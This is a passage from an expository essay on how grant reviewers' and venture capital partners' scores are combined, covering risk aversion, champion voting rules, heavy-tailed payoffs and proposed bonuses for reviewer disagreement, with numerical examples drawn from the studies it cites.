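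Franzoni and Stephan also argue that failed research seldom does the kind of damage a failed investment does. The funder loses what the project cost, but what is known usually stays the same. They suggest that review panels nevertheless try to avoid funding projects that produce nothing, and so concentrate on why a project might not work. Gallo and Schmaling's experiment is consistent with this, since a proposal's risks predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than its strengths did. But the experiment can't show that reviewers gave risk too much weight, because that depends on how large the potential losses and gains were.

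### Judging before anyone knows the result

As noted earlier, reviewers can doubt a proposal to test an unusual idea and still value the finished result. Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, show how this discourages unpopular proposals even when everyone is rational. They calculate the value of an experiment like this:

value = sum over possible results of (probability of the result) × (value of the change in beliefs)

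Suppose a scientist is certain of a claim that everyone else gives a 10 percent chance of being true, and an experiment could settle it. In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, the value of a conclusive result is the square of the change in belief. The scientist expects everyone to move from 10 percent to 100 percent, which is worth 0.9², or 0.81. Reviewers see only a 10 percent chance of that, and a 90 percent chance that they will move from 10 percent to zero, which is worth 0.01. They therefore value the proposal at 0.09. They would value a conclusive experiment at 0.25 if everyone thought the claim was equally likely to be true or false.

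If the scientist turns out to be right, the same reviewers will value the finished paper at 0.81. But they weren't unfair to the proposal, because nine in ten such scientists would be wrong if the reviewers' beliefs were accurate.

Reviewers can also undervalue experiments on contested questions. Gross and Bergstrom imagine an experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars, in a field where 70 percent of researchers are sure there isn't and 30 percent are sure there is. The experiment is worth 1 to a researcher whose mind it changes and 0 to one who learns nothing. A reviewer on either side who asks "What would I learn?" will value it at 0, because they are sure it will confirm what they already believe. A panel of such reviewers would unanimously reject an experiment that is bound to change many people's minds.

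If the reviewers instead ask what their colleagues would learn, the 70 percent who doubt there is life on Mars will expect to convert the 30 percent who believe there is, and the believers will expect to convert the doubters. The average value is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. In the researchers' experience, funders often don't tell reviewers which question to answer. The researchers suspect that reviewers from outside the specialty are more likely to rely on their own beliefs because they don't know how the field is divided, which they could learn in a panel discussion.

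### Why applicants play safe

Applicants may hold back bold ideas whatever reviewers think. Suppose a safe project is certain to produce a result worth 1, while a risky one has a 20 percent chance of producing a result worth 10. The risky project is worth twice as much on average, and a field that ran a hundred of them would gain much more than it would from a hundred safe ones. But an applicant with only one project has an 80 percent chance of producing nothing, which could hurt their career.

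Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, explain why it is hard to encourage scientists to take risks, whether by protecting those whose projects fail or by offering much larger rewards for major discoveries. Other scientists see a researcher's results but not how hard the researcher worked or how risky the project was, so they cannot tell whether a failure came from bad luck or laziness. Protecting people who fail would therefore weaken the incentive to work. Large enough rewards for major discoveries would encourage risk, but they would make scientists' livelihoods so uncertain that scientists would be worse off. Since scientists largely set their own system of rewards, they choose one that encourages less risk than would be best for progress.

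The model assumes that all scientists are alike and that each carries out a single study. Someone with several projects could balance a risky one with safer ones. Still, there is some evidence that scientists hold back. Gross and Bergstrom's 2021 paper cites a survey of researchers who had received rapid grants for work on Covid-19, in which 44 percent said that with steady, unrestricted funding they would pursue hypotheses that others considered unlikely. Changing how a panel combines scores can't help ideas that never reach it.

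### What a whole field needs

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a community can do badly even when each member makes the most reasonable choice. In one example, chemists have two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. They all agree that one is more promising, so they all use it. They still haven't found the structure, and nobody has tried the other method.

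Kitcher assumes that a method used by n people has a chance p(1 − e^(−kn)) of success, where p is its chance with unlimited effort and k is how quickly effort pays off. Each additional person adds less than the one before. If only one method can succeed and there are N people, the number who should use the better method is:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 100 chemists, the better method has p₁ = 0.6, the other has p₂ = 0.3, and k is 0.05. The chance of success is about 60 percent if everyone uses the better method, and 83 percent if 57 use it and 43 use the other. Even if p₂ were only 0.05, a quarter of the chemists should use the worse method, although this would raise the chance of success by less than 3 percentage points. With p₂ back at 0.3 but only ten chemists, all ten should use the better method.

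Whether to fund an unpopular project therefore depends on how many people are already working on the alternatives, and a score for the project alone leaves that out. A reviewer can think an idea is probably wrong and still think somebody should pursue it. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that continents couldn't move. Kitcher thinks it was good for geology that Alexander du Toit and a few others kept working on continental drift anyway.

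In medicine, for example, too few researchers persisted with the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. Most gave it up after a 1954 study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach. The study had used a stain that doesn't show the responsible species well. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that bacteria were the main cause. The researchers who gave up the idea had sensibly relied on what looked like the best evidence.

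The philosopher Kyle Stanford, in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015), argues that science has become worse at protecting unpopular ideas. Wealthy amateurs once studied whatever they liked, while modern scientists depend on their colleagues' approval for jobs and grants. He was responding to the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber, who had suggested in 2008 that today's scientific communities may explore more alternatives than earlier ones did, even if individual scientists are no better at it. Godfrey-Smith pointed to the size of modern communities and the flow of information within them. Stanford accepts that they are larger and better connected, but notes that better connections can also do harm. In models by Zollman, scientists who exchange more information agree sooner but are more likely to settle on the wrong theory.

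These arguments don't support every unpopular project. Kitcher also considers methods that make little progress until enough people use them. If no method can reach that point without nearly everyone's help, the whole community should use the better one. In the simulation in Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), mavericks raised the productivity of more conventional scientists, so a mixture did best in many fields. But Pöyhönen's *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (2017) extended that approach and found that diversity helped only when the problems were difficult enough.

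### How to tell caution from bias

Lower acceptance rates for unconventional work don't prove bias, because reviewers who mark down unconventional ideas for good reason would also accept fewer of them. A better test is to compare the outcomes of unconventional and ordinary projects that barely won funding. If reviewers hold unconventional projects to a higher standard, the unconventional ones should do better.

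Comparing the average quality of all the winners would be misleading. In the earlier competition with a cutoff of 6, fair reviewers would fund familiar projects with an average quality of 6.4 and unfamiliar ones with an average of 6.2. If the reviewers unfairly took another 0.2 points off every unfamiliar proposal, the unfamiliar winners would average 6.3, which is still below the familiar winners even though the reviewers had held them to a higher standard. The researchers would also need to follow the projects long enough, since highly novel papers tend to gain recognition late.

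An experiment could test this by giving some reviewers stronger evidence, such as pilot results. In the example, evidence that cut the error variance from 4 to 0.25 should raise the unfamiliar idea's score from 5.6 to 7.4. A reviewer who expected only a 4 from unconventional ideas should still give it 7.2. If reviewers with this evidence still marked the idea down heavily, neither uncertainty nor a modestly lower expectation could explain the lower score.

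Stanford cites a 2000 experiment in which reviewers rated made-up studies of conventional treatments higher than studies of unorthodox ones with equally strong evidence. This could be rational, because a surprising claim needs more evidence to be as believable. Stanford also cites a 1977 experiment in which the ratings are harder to defend. Referees who presumably agreed with a manuscript's theoretical perspective gave higher ratings to its methods and presentation of data, not just its overall contribution. Even then, a referee who can't check everything may reasonably suspect a hidden flaw when a result is surprising.

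Journals could rule out that explanation by having referees rate the methods before they see the results. Some already do this through Registered Reports. But Gross and Bergstrom expect this format to favor safer experiments, because reviewers again have to judge the work before anyone knows how it will turn out.

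## When is the average the wrong way to combine scores?

Averaging is close to the best rule when all the reviewers judge the same quality and make independent mistakes. It does worse when each reviewer knows about a different part of a project's value, or when the scoring scale makes an extremely valuable project look only slightly better than a good one. Many venture capital firms avoid the problem by letting one enthusiastic partner approve an early investment. Whether a similar rule would work for research depends on how much of its value comes from a few extreme successes, and on whether reviewers can recognize those in advance.

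### One quality or several parts

*Interpreted and generated signals* (Hong and Page, 2009) distinguishes two reasons why people's estimates differ. Generated signals are like repeated measurements of one quantity, each with its own random error. Interpreted signals come from people who look at different things. For example, one forecaster may judge a company by its technology and another by what its managers say.

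Suppose five reviewers each estimate that a proposal is worth 10 more than the average proposal. If they are all judging the same quality, 10 is a good combined estimate, and if their errors follow a bell curve, no other unbiased method is more precise. But suppose the proposal's value is the sum of five unrelated parts, and each reviewer can see only one. Each finds that their part is worth 10 more than average and assumes the other parts are average. The proposal is worth 50 more than average, but the mean of the estimates is still 10.

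Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, tested which explanation fits real forecasts better, using probability forecasts of political events and 416 students' guesses at the weights of 20 people in photographs. On both, methods based on people using different information beat standard methods based on random error. They also cite a proof that a weighted average of well-calibrated forecasts is always too cautious, as in the double discounting described earlier.

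This matters most for rare events. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, point out that people underestimate the combined strength of two weak signs of a rare event. Suppose 1 percent of proposals lead to a breakthrough, and a reviewer is ten times as likely to be impressed by one of those as by any other. If one reviewer is impressed, the chance of a breakthrough rises to about 9 percent. If two are impressed for independent reasons, it rises to about 50 percent, but the average of their two estimates is still about 9 percent.

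An average that is too cautious can still rank proposals correctly. In the example with five parts, the mean is always a fifth of the true value, so ranking by the mean gives the right order. The ranking can be wrong when reviewers have to convert their estimates into scores on a short scale.

### Averaging scores is not averaging payoffs

Suppose five reviewers each expect a payoff of 10 from project A and score it 7. Two of them expect 100 from project B and score it 9, while the other three expect nothing and score it 2. B's average expected payoff is 40, four times A's, but its average score is 4.8, compared with 7 for A.

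The two averages disagree because the scale compresses large payoffs. The first 10 units of payoff raise a score by five points, and the next 90 raise it by only two. Ranking by mean score is guaranteed to match ranking by mean payoff only if every point represents the same increase in payoff. On a scale like that, with 1 for a payoff of zero and 9 for a payoff of 100, A would score 1.8, which few reviewers would give a solid project.

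But the two enthusiasts may be wrong. If B is worth 100 when they are right and nothing when they are wrong, averaging the payoffs to 40 assumes they have a 40 percent chance of being right, only because they are two of the five reviewers. B is the better bet if their chance is above 10 percent, but it may not be even 10 percent. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, specialists were much more accurate about the proposals they disliked than about the ones they loved. The optimizer's curse applies to the highest estimated payoffs too.

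### How venture capital firms vote

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has complained that firms where every partner scores a deal end up with "the mush in the middle." He says Google, Facebook, eBay and Oracle had massive flaws early on, but also overpowering strengths. These examples alone are weak evidence, because many startups with massive flaws fail.

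Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, asked 55 of the largest US venture capital firms how their partners vote, and 35 replied. For seed investments, the earliest stage, 60 percent of the firms used a champion rule, which lets one partner invest whatever the others think. Another 30 percent let one partner invest unless a colleague vetoed the deal. Only 20 percent used a champion rule at the next stage, and even fewer did for mature startups, where firms usually required a majority or unanimous vote. Most of the firms invest at every stage, so differences between firms don't fully explain the pattern.

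The survey shows what firms do, not whether it works. To explain why it might, Malenko and colleagues built a mathematical model. A project's value is the sum of M separate parts, such as its technology, its market and its team:

V = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_M

The parts are independent and each is worth zero on average, so a typical project isn't worth the investment cost I. Each of the N partners knows the exact value of one part and nothing about the others. They vote yes or no, and the firm invests if at least k vote yes. The threshold k is 1 under a champion rule and N under unanimity.

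A partner's vote changes the outcome only when exactly k − 1 colleagues have voted yes, so a partner should vote as if that were the case. They should vote yes if their own part is worth more than a cutoff, c, which solves this equation:

c + (k − 1) × (average part above c) + (N − k) × (average part below c) = I

Suppose five partners are considering a project that costs 1. The project's value is the sum of five independent parts, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each partner sees one part. A partner should vote yes if their part is worth more than about 1.5 under a champion rule, where one yes vote is enough, 0.3 if three votes are needed, and −0.7 under unanimity. Partners should be choosier under a champion rule because their vote matters only when all four colleagues have said no, which suggests the other parts are weak.

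A firm that lowers its threshold may therefore approve fewer extra projects than it expects. After missing many startups that later succeeded, the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson began to require only one yes vote to invest. *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020) introduces experiments on voting thresholds with this case and warns that a new threshold may not have the intended effect.

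### Why one part can dominate the total

Whether a champion rule is a good idea depends on how projects become exceptional. If the parts of a project's quality follow bell curves, an exceptional project is usually very good in several ways. For two independent parts, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance that both exceed 3 is about 1 in 550,000, while the chance that either exceeds 6 is about 1 in 500 million. A total above 6 is therefore far more likely to come from two strong parts than from one extraordinary part.

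Heavy tails reverse this. In a Pareto distribution, a standard model of very unequal outcomes, the chance that a part exceeds x is (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest possible value and a sets how quickly large values become rare. If m is 1 and a is 1.7, the chance that both parts exceed 50 is about 1 in 600,000, but the chance that either exceeds 100 is about 1 in 1,300. So a total above 100 will nearly always come from a single very large part, with the other part of ordinary size.

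Statisticians call this the catastrophe principle, because it also describes insurance claims, where one disaster can account for most of a year's losses. For a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, as t becomes very large:

(chance that the largest part exceeds t) / (chance that the sum exceeds t) → 1

When a startup is exceptional, then, one partner will probably see something extraordinary in it while the others see nothing special. A champion rule accepts such a startup, but a majority rule may reject it. If the partners can judge only N of a startup's M parts, the champion rule accepts only N/M of the most extreme startups, because nobody on the committee can judge the extraordinary part of the rest. Malenko and colleagues prove that the champion rule still rejects fewer of these startups than any rule that requires more votes.

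A champion rule misses projects that are fairly good in many ways but extraordinary in none. It has the highest expected value only if enough of the total value comes from the extraordinary ones.

To see how large the difference could be, Malenko and colleagues worked through an example with a Pareto distribution where a is 1.7. Five partners see five of a project's 20 parts, half of all projects fail whatever their quality, and under the champion rule the partners accept 1 percent of the projects they consider. The table shows the results for a fund that makes 25 investments.

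| Votes needed out of five | Chance that one investment returns at least tenfold | Chance that at least one of 25 does |
|---|---|---|
| One (champion rule) | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| Three (majority) | 0.9% | 20.2% |
| Five (unanimity) | 0.65% | 15% |

These returns ignore the years investors have to wait for their money. If the return must be tenfold after adjusting for the wait, the chances in the last column fall to about 26, 7 and 5 percent. Malenko and colleagues also concede that treating the parts as independent exaggerates the champion rule's advantage. If a startup with a great product usually has a great team too, several partners will be impressed and it will pass under the majority rule too.

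### Pet projects

The champion rule stops working if partners care too much about the part they know. In Malenko and colleagues' model, each partner multiplies the value of their own part by α and gives less weight to the others. With five partners and an α of 3, a partner weights their own part by 3 and each other part by one half. When α reaches 5, partners ignore the other parts and vote yes whenever their own is worth more than a fifth of the project's cost.

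In the earlier bell-curve example, the cutoff under a champion rule would drop from 1.5 to 0.2. The firm would then accept about 93 percent of projects instead of 28 percent, even though the average project is worth less than it costs. Malenko and colleagues prove that when α is close to its maximum, some rule that requires more votes does better than a champion rule, even with heavy tails.

Even unselfish partners can have a high α if they trust their own expertise more than their colleagues'. Research reviewers could easily make the same mistake, since a specialist may think a proposal's use of their favorite method matters more than anything else about it.

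In *Catching outliers*, the version the *Journal of Finance* accepted in July 2024, Malenko and colleagues still conclude that a champion rule is best when project values are sufficiently heavy-tailed and that more agreement is better otherwise. They also report that the firms said they used the rule to "catch outliers." The survey percentages and the example with 25 investments come from the 2020 version.

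Neither version is really an argument against averaging. The 2020 version compares different numbers of yes votes, not mean scores. If the partners honestly reported what their parts were worth, the firm could add up the reports to get the total value of everything they had seen, and ranking projects by the mean report would give the same order as ranking them by that total. The firm misses the exceptional project only when partners have to turn their reports into votes or scores with an upper limit. Suppose one project has parts worth 50, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and another has five parts worth 5 each. The first is worth twice as much. But if parts worth 0, 5 and 50 get scores of 4, 6 and 9, the first project has a mean score of 5 and the second 6.

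### A comparison using real scores

Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, studied a US startup accelerator, a program that gives young companies money and training. The accelerator chose startups by the judges' average score after a second interview. Fitzgerald and Ray worked out which startups it would have chosen by the highest score any judge gave, then compared the 48 favored only by average score with the 63 favored only by highest score.

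The startups favored by the average were 11 percentage points less likely to go out of business. Those favored by the highest score later had valuations about 45 percent higher, which gives some support to the idea that champions find outliers. However, that difference was weakly significant, and only 79 of the 111 startups had a known valuation. If failed startups were less likely to have one, the comparison would make the highest-score group look better than it was, because more of its startups failed.

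The accelerator also invested in all the startups favored by the average and none of the others. Its money and training may explain why more of the startups it backed survived. But the startups favored by the highest score reached their valuations without its help.

A champion may also be enthusiastic for the wrong reasons. Judges working alone scored startups 8 to 11 percent higher when the founders shared their gender, ethnicity or university. Fitzgerald and Ray found no such difference after group interviews and discussion.

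### Other ways to combine scores

The table applies several rules to projects A and B. A's five scores are all 7, and B's are 9, 9, 2, 2 and 2.

| Rule | A | B | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 7 | 4.8 | Every point is worth the same, and errors cancel out | A huge payoff counts for little more than a good one |
| Median score | 7 | 2 | The middle reviewer is about right | A minority has no influence, even if it is right |
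| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest scores | 7 | 4.3 | The most extreme scores are probably mistakes | It can discard the only reviewer who noticed a flaw or a breakthrough |
| Highest score | 7 | 9 | One reviewer can recognize an exceptional project | One lenient or careless reviewer is enough |
| Upper quantile, here the second-highest score | 7 | 9 | A strong minority can recognize an exceptional project | It misses an idea that only one reviewer understands |
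| Mean estimated payoff | 10 | 40 | Reviewers can estimate payoffs and will do so honestly | One inflated estimate can decide the ranking |

The median and the trimmed mean reduce the influence of a lone critic, but also of a lone supporter. The earlier proposal with scores of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 3 misses a funding line of 8.0 on its mean but gets a 9 under both rules. A proposal with scores of 9, 5, 5, 5 and 5 falls from 5.8 to 5 under either rule. The median is also less precise than the mean when errors follow a bell curve, so a median of five scores is about as precise as a mean of three or four.

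The highest score is usually too high, as in the optimizer's curse. If reviewers' errors follow a bell curve, it is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three reviewers and 1.54 with ten, so a funder who ranked proposals by their highest score would need the same number of reviewers for each. Using an upper quantile reduces the problem because one reviewer's mistake can't decide the result, but two lenient reviewers out of five still could.

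Averaging estimated payoffs is the only rule in the table that accounts for how much B could be worth, but it is also the easiest to distort. If one of A's reviewers wrote 1,000 instead of 10, A's mean would rise from 10 to 208 and overtake B's. Reviewers would have a strong reason to exaggerate, and even honest ones may have no idea whether a discovery is worth 100 or 1,000.

Funders could also ask each reviewer to rank the proposals and add up the ranks. In *Organizational Selection of Innovation*, Böttcher and Klingebiel (2024) simulated three reviewers choosing ten projects out of 100. The reviewers made larger errors on projects further from their expertise. When all three had the same expertise, ranking picked the best project about 63 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for averaging. In one run with three projects, the reviewers estimated the best one at 7.1, 4.4 and −11.7.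 The third estimate pulled the project's average below zero, but in the rankings it could only put the project last on one reviewer's list.

Real scores limit such errors, however, because no reviewer can give a −11.7 on a scale from 1 to 9. Averaging also did better than ranking once there were more than about ten reviewers. It improved relative to ranking when each reviewer saw only ten of the projects, as often happens in peer review, because adding up a few short rankings produces many ties.

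Böttcher and Klingebiel suggest that ranking gives reviewers little opportunity to be dishonest. This seems too optimistic, because a reviewer can help a favorite by ranking its strongest rival last.

Their simulation also gives little evidence about extreme successes, because it spreads quality evenly from −5 to 5. The best of 100 projects is worth about 4.9 on average and the tenth best about 4.0. Ranks ignore how much better one project is than another, which matters more when payoffs are very unequal. If the five reviewers ranked only A and B, A would win by three votes to two.

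### Are research payoffs heavy-tailed?

The case for a champion rule depends on how much of the total value comes from the best few projects. In a Pareto distribution, the best share p of projects produces this share of the total:

p^(1 − 1/a)

When *a* is 1.7, as in the example from Malenko and colleagues, the best 1 percent of projects produces 15 percent of the value and the best 10 percent produces 39 percent. When *a* is 3, the best 1 percent produces less than 5 percent, so missing those projects would lose much less of the value.

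Startup returns are extremely uneven, especially at the seed stage. Malenko and colleagues obtained returns for 8,603 investment rounds. At least three-quarters of the seed rounds returned nothing, but the best 1 percent returned about 125 times the investment or more. The best 1 percent of the latest-stage rounds returned about 20 times or more.

The evidence for research is less direct. Malenko and colleagues cite Scherer and Harhoff (2000) for the finding that technological innovation has heavy-tailed returns, as venture capital does. Barnett and colleagues found that citations to research grants are also very uneven.

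But citations may overstate or understate how unequal the real payoffs are. A paper on a convenient statistical method can get thousands of citations without changing what anyone discovers. A paper on a treatment that saves a million lives may get only a few times as many citations as a good paper about a rare disease.

Even if research payoffs are heavy-tailed, a champion rule helps only if reviewers can see in advance what will make a project exceptional. A project may become important because of a laboratory accident or a use that nobody foresaw. In that case, the value reviewers can foresee could follow a bell curve even though the payoffs don't, and a lone enthusiast may just have badly overrated the project. Malenko and colleagues couldn't rule this out even for startups, because they had data on returns but not on what the partners knew when they voted.

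Adding up a project's parts may also be wrong for research. A study of an important question is worth little if its method can't answer the question, so its value may be closer to a product:

value = importance × chance that the method works

When a study's value is the product of its parts, a great strength in one part can't make up for a fatal flaw in another, and the lone critic who has found the flaw may know more than all the supporters. Averaging can still work well if each reviewer scores a different part and adds a point each time that part's value doubles, because the mean then ranks studies in the same order as their products. But the scale fails at the bottom, since a worthless method can't score below 1. Scores of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 have a mean of 7.4, even if the 1 means that the study will produce nothing.

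When projects could do great harm, the argument for a champion rule becomes an argument for a veto. Malenko and colleagues show that if the heavy tail consists of losses, unanimity is the only voting rule sure to reject the worst projects. Franzoni and Stephan point out that failed research seldom does that kind of damage. The argument could still apply to a trial of a drug that might seriously injure patients.

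## Should disagreement earn a bonus?

A funder can keep the mean and add some credit for disagreement. With a disagreement bonus, reviewers score a proposal as usual and the funder ranks it by:

adjusted score = x̄ + k × s²

Here x̄ is the mean score, s² is the variance and k is how much the funder values disagreement. If k is zero, this is the mean rule. In one experiment, biomedical scientists chose as if k were 0.1 or lower. Using such a value would change about one in twenty of the proposals that get funded. Nobody has shown that the new choices would be better.

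### Why a funder might want disagreement

Linton (2016), in *Improving the Peer review process*, borrowed an argument for a bonus from finance. An option is the right to buy something later at a fixed price. In the Black-Scholes model, the standard formula for pricing options, an option is worth more when the price varies more, because the holder gains if the price rises and can decline to buy if it falls. Linton applies the model to research projects, using both the mean and standard deviation of reviewers' scores. The projects with the most disagreement then sometimes win without having the highest average.

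A funder that can stop a project after a bad early result benefits from uncertainty about its value, as with the cheap pilot projects discussed earlier.

It is less clear that reviewers' scores measure this kind of uncertainty. Five reviewers may all think a project has a one-in-ten chance of transforming its field and all give it a 6. The outcome is very uncertain, but the scores have zero variance. Scores can also vary just because one reviewer is severe. A funder that wants to know about risk could ask reviewers about it directly. In a pilot described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Predicting Progress*, reviewers estimated each milestone's chance of success and its impact if the project reached it, and the funder could calculate the expected value from those estimates.

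In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *A Vision of Metascience* (2022), Michael Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu suggest that a funder could support only proposals that some reviewers love and others hate. One of their reasons is that a proposal everyone likes will get funded elsewhere, so a funder makes more of a difference by backing one that others would reject. That could make sense for a small foundation surrounded by conventional funders. If NIH did it, there might not be enough money elsewhere for the projects everyone likes.

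In *Reforming Peer Review at NIH*, Buck (2022) and two co-signers made the more modest proposal that NIH experiment with funding some applications that get both high and low ratings, and that panel members not see each other's comments. Buck cites an experiment in which 369 reviewers assessed 97 health proposals and then saw scores that supposedly came from other reviewers. Those who saw lower scores reduced their own by 0.76 points on average, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. Discussion may therefore remove disagreement mostly by lowering the high scores, so a funder would have to calculate any bonus from scores given before discussion.

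Buck also cites a study of a British research council in which a single negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from about 55 percent to 25 percent, even when the other reviews were very favorable. An ordinary average can have this effect when the funding line is near the top of the scale, as in the earlier example, where one critic outweighed four supporters.

Scores with two peaks, one high and one low, can also be a sign of dishonest reviewing. Carson and colleagues cite a grant-writing guide that describes reviewers inflating the scores of proposals they like and lowering those of competitors. NIH has since changed its scoring system, and two-peaked scores are now rare there.

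### Letting scientists choose

Carson and colleagues tested whether scientists would follow the mean rule if the decision were theirs. They emailed researchers who had won NIH grants between 2012 and 2016. Of the 6,088 who had a working address and didn't decline, 563 finished, a response rate of 9.2 percent. Of those, 313 were in the main study and 250 were in a separate study of budgets.

In the main study, each participant ranked four projects in order of funding priority, and did this four times with different projects. Each project had the title of a real NIH grant, an abstract that participants could open, and thirty scores from an imaginary panel, along with their average and a measure of their spread. The researchers assigned the scores at random, so a project's scores had nothing to do with its actual quality. They then fitted this model:

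chance of choosing a project = F(α + β₁ × mean + β₂ × variance)

F converts any number into a probability, and α adjusts for differences between participants. β₂ was positive; it would have been zero if scientists cared only about the mean. Raising a project's mean by one standard deviation increased the chance that a participant chose it by 18 percentage points, from a baseline of 33 percent. Raising its variance by one standard deviation increased the chance by 1.8 points.

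Carson and colleagues report that participants would accept a mean 0.1 points lower in exchange for one more unit of variance. At that rate, a proposal with a mean of 7.0 and a variance of 4 is as attractive as one with a mean of 7.3 and a variance of 1.

The true rate is probably lower. The reported figure matches the ratio of the two effects above, but those are measured in standard deviations, not points. The standard deviation of the means was about 0.8 points, so the rate in points would also be 0.1 only if the standard deviation of the variances was about 0.8. That seems unlikely, because some projects had variances of 2.3, 3.3 and 9.5. If the standard deviation of the variances was 2.5, one unit of variance was equivalent to only about 0.03 points.

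Participants liked disagreement more when a project was close to their own research, as measured by keyword overlap. At average overlap, the variance of the ratings mattered about 10 percent as much as their mean. It mattered 16 percent as much when overlap was one standard deviation higher, and hardly at all when it was one standard deviation lower. The effect of overlap appeared among participants who said they always opened the abstracts, but not among those who seldom or never did.

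This suggests that specialists aren't especially afraid of contested work in their own area, but it doesn't show that they would choose well. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, specialists often overrated the proposals they loved. Franzoni and colleagues checked whether this was because specialists preferred novel proposals, which might fail more often, and found that specialists generally didn't prefer them.

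The participants showed no preference for two-peaked scores, which counts against Buck's version of the idea. But the estimate's margin of error is wide enough to include a preference more than twice as strong as the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in variance.

Another result is hard to reconcile with a preference for variance. Replacing a 5 with a 9 helped a project about as much as replacing a 5 with a 1 hurt it. If the two effects were exactly equal, replacing two 5s with a 9 and a 1, which increases the variance but not the mean, would make no difference. The 9 helped slightly more than the 1 hurt, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

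### When money is tight

Carson and colleagues used the budget study to test a claim by Francis Collins, a former NIH director, that peer review becomes more conservative when money is short. Participants chose four of ten projects to fund, then said which one they would drop if they could afford only three and which they would add if they could afford five.

The projects that participants dropped had lower means and higher variances than those they kept, which supports Collins. But when participants had more money, the projects they added had about the same variance as those they left out, after adjusting for the mean.

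When participants added a fifth project, they showed no preference for proposals that experts disagreed about. This weakens the case for a bonus, because they were choosing between proposals near the funding line, the only ones for which a small bonus matters.

### How many decisions would change?

Carson and colleagues applied the preferences from the main study to four sets of scores: their own, those from the replica of NIH's process by Pier's team, and those from two real research competitions. On average, 4 to 6 percent of the funded projects would lose their places to others, depending on how many projects the funder could afford. The share was about 10 percent using the preferences of participants close to a project's field, which is the figure in the paper's abstract. In one set of scores it reached 20 percent.

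The researchers also suggest using variance only to break ties. In the replica of NIH's process, five applications had a mean of 7. The one with a variance of 4.7 would rank first, the three at 1 would stay tied behind it, and the one at 0.7 would rank last.

However, the variance in a small panel's scores is largely luck. The participants saw thirty scores for each project. If reviewers score independently, the typical error in the variance is about 26 percent with thirty reviewers and 100 percent with three. A scientist who would accept a mean score 0.1 points lower in exchange for an extra unit of variance among thirty reviewers should accept a smaller drop when there are only three.

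### Lone critics and lone admirers

The proposal with scores of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 3 has a mean of 7.8 and misses a funding line of 8.0. Its variance is 5.76, so at the reported rate of 0.1 it gets a bonus of 0.58, which lifts it to about 8.4, above the line. The funder has no more money than before, so bonuses for other proposals would raise the line. If the proposals near the line have a variance of about 1, the line rises to about 8.1 and this proposal still passes. At a rate of 0.03, its bonus would be less than 0.2 and it would narrowly fail.

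A proposal with scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 9 has the same variance and gets the same bonus. Variance squares each score's distance from the mean, so it doesn't matter whether the unusual score is high or low.

| Scores | Mean | Variance | Mean + 0.1 × variance | Skewness | Number of 9s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 | undefined | 0 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 3 | 7.8 | 5.76 | 8.4 | −1.5 | 4 |
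| 9, 9, 9, 3, 3 | 6.6 | 8.64 | 7.5 | −0.4 | 3 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 9 | 4.2 | 5.76 | 4.8 | +1.5 | 1 |

The bonus is too small to get the lone admirer's proposal funded. Raising its score from 4.2 to 8.0 would require a k of 0.66. But once k is above about 0.21, a proposal with five 9s would score higher if one reviewer changed their 9 to a 3.

Even when k is only 0.1, a critic can help a proposal by being harsher. If the lone critic gives a 1 instead of a 3, the mean falls from 7.8 to 7.4, but the variance rises to 10.24 and the adjusted score rises from 8.38 to 8.42. Lowering a score always raises the adjusted score if that score is already more than 1/(2k) points below the mean, which is five points here. A large enough drop can also raise it when the score starts slightly closer to the mean, as in this example. Anyone who knows the formula could exploit this.

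A funder can tell the two kinds of proposal apart by their skewness, which cubes the distances instead of squaring them:

skewness = average of [(x − x̄) / s]³

Cubing keeps the sign, so skewness is negative when the unusual score is low and positive when it is high. Carson and colleagues added skewness to their model and found that participants preferred projects with higher skewness, and that skewness mattered about as much as variance. Most of the projects had a few unusually low scores, so higher skewness generally meant a more balanced spread rather than one unusually high score.

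Skewness has its own weakness, because it ignores how high the scores are. Scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2 have the same skewness as 3, 3, 3, 3 and 9, although nobody liked the first proposal.

Counting the top scores is simpler. A funder that wanted to overrule lone critics could give a second look to any proposal with at least four 9s among its five scores, and one that wanted to find proposals with a lone admirer could look at those with a single 9. The count can't replace the mean, though, because a proposal with five 8s has no 9s.

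### An untested idea

The main limit of the experiment by Carson and colleagues is that it measured scientists' preferences, not projects' success. The participants may have believed that disagreement signals a promising idea, but *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* found no link between disagreement and later citations among 227 funded grants. Carson and colleagues also couldn't test this belief on past NIH grants, because the agency wouldn't give researchers access to individual reviewers' scores.

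More direct evidence may come from an experiment on decision rules by Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan with the Novo Nordisk Foundation. It was under way in June 2023, according to Carson and colleagues, but no results appear to be public as of December 2026.

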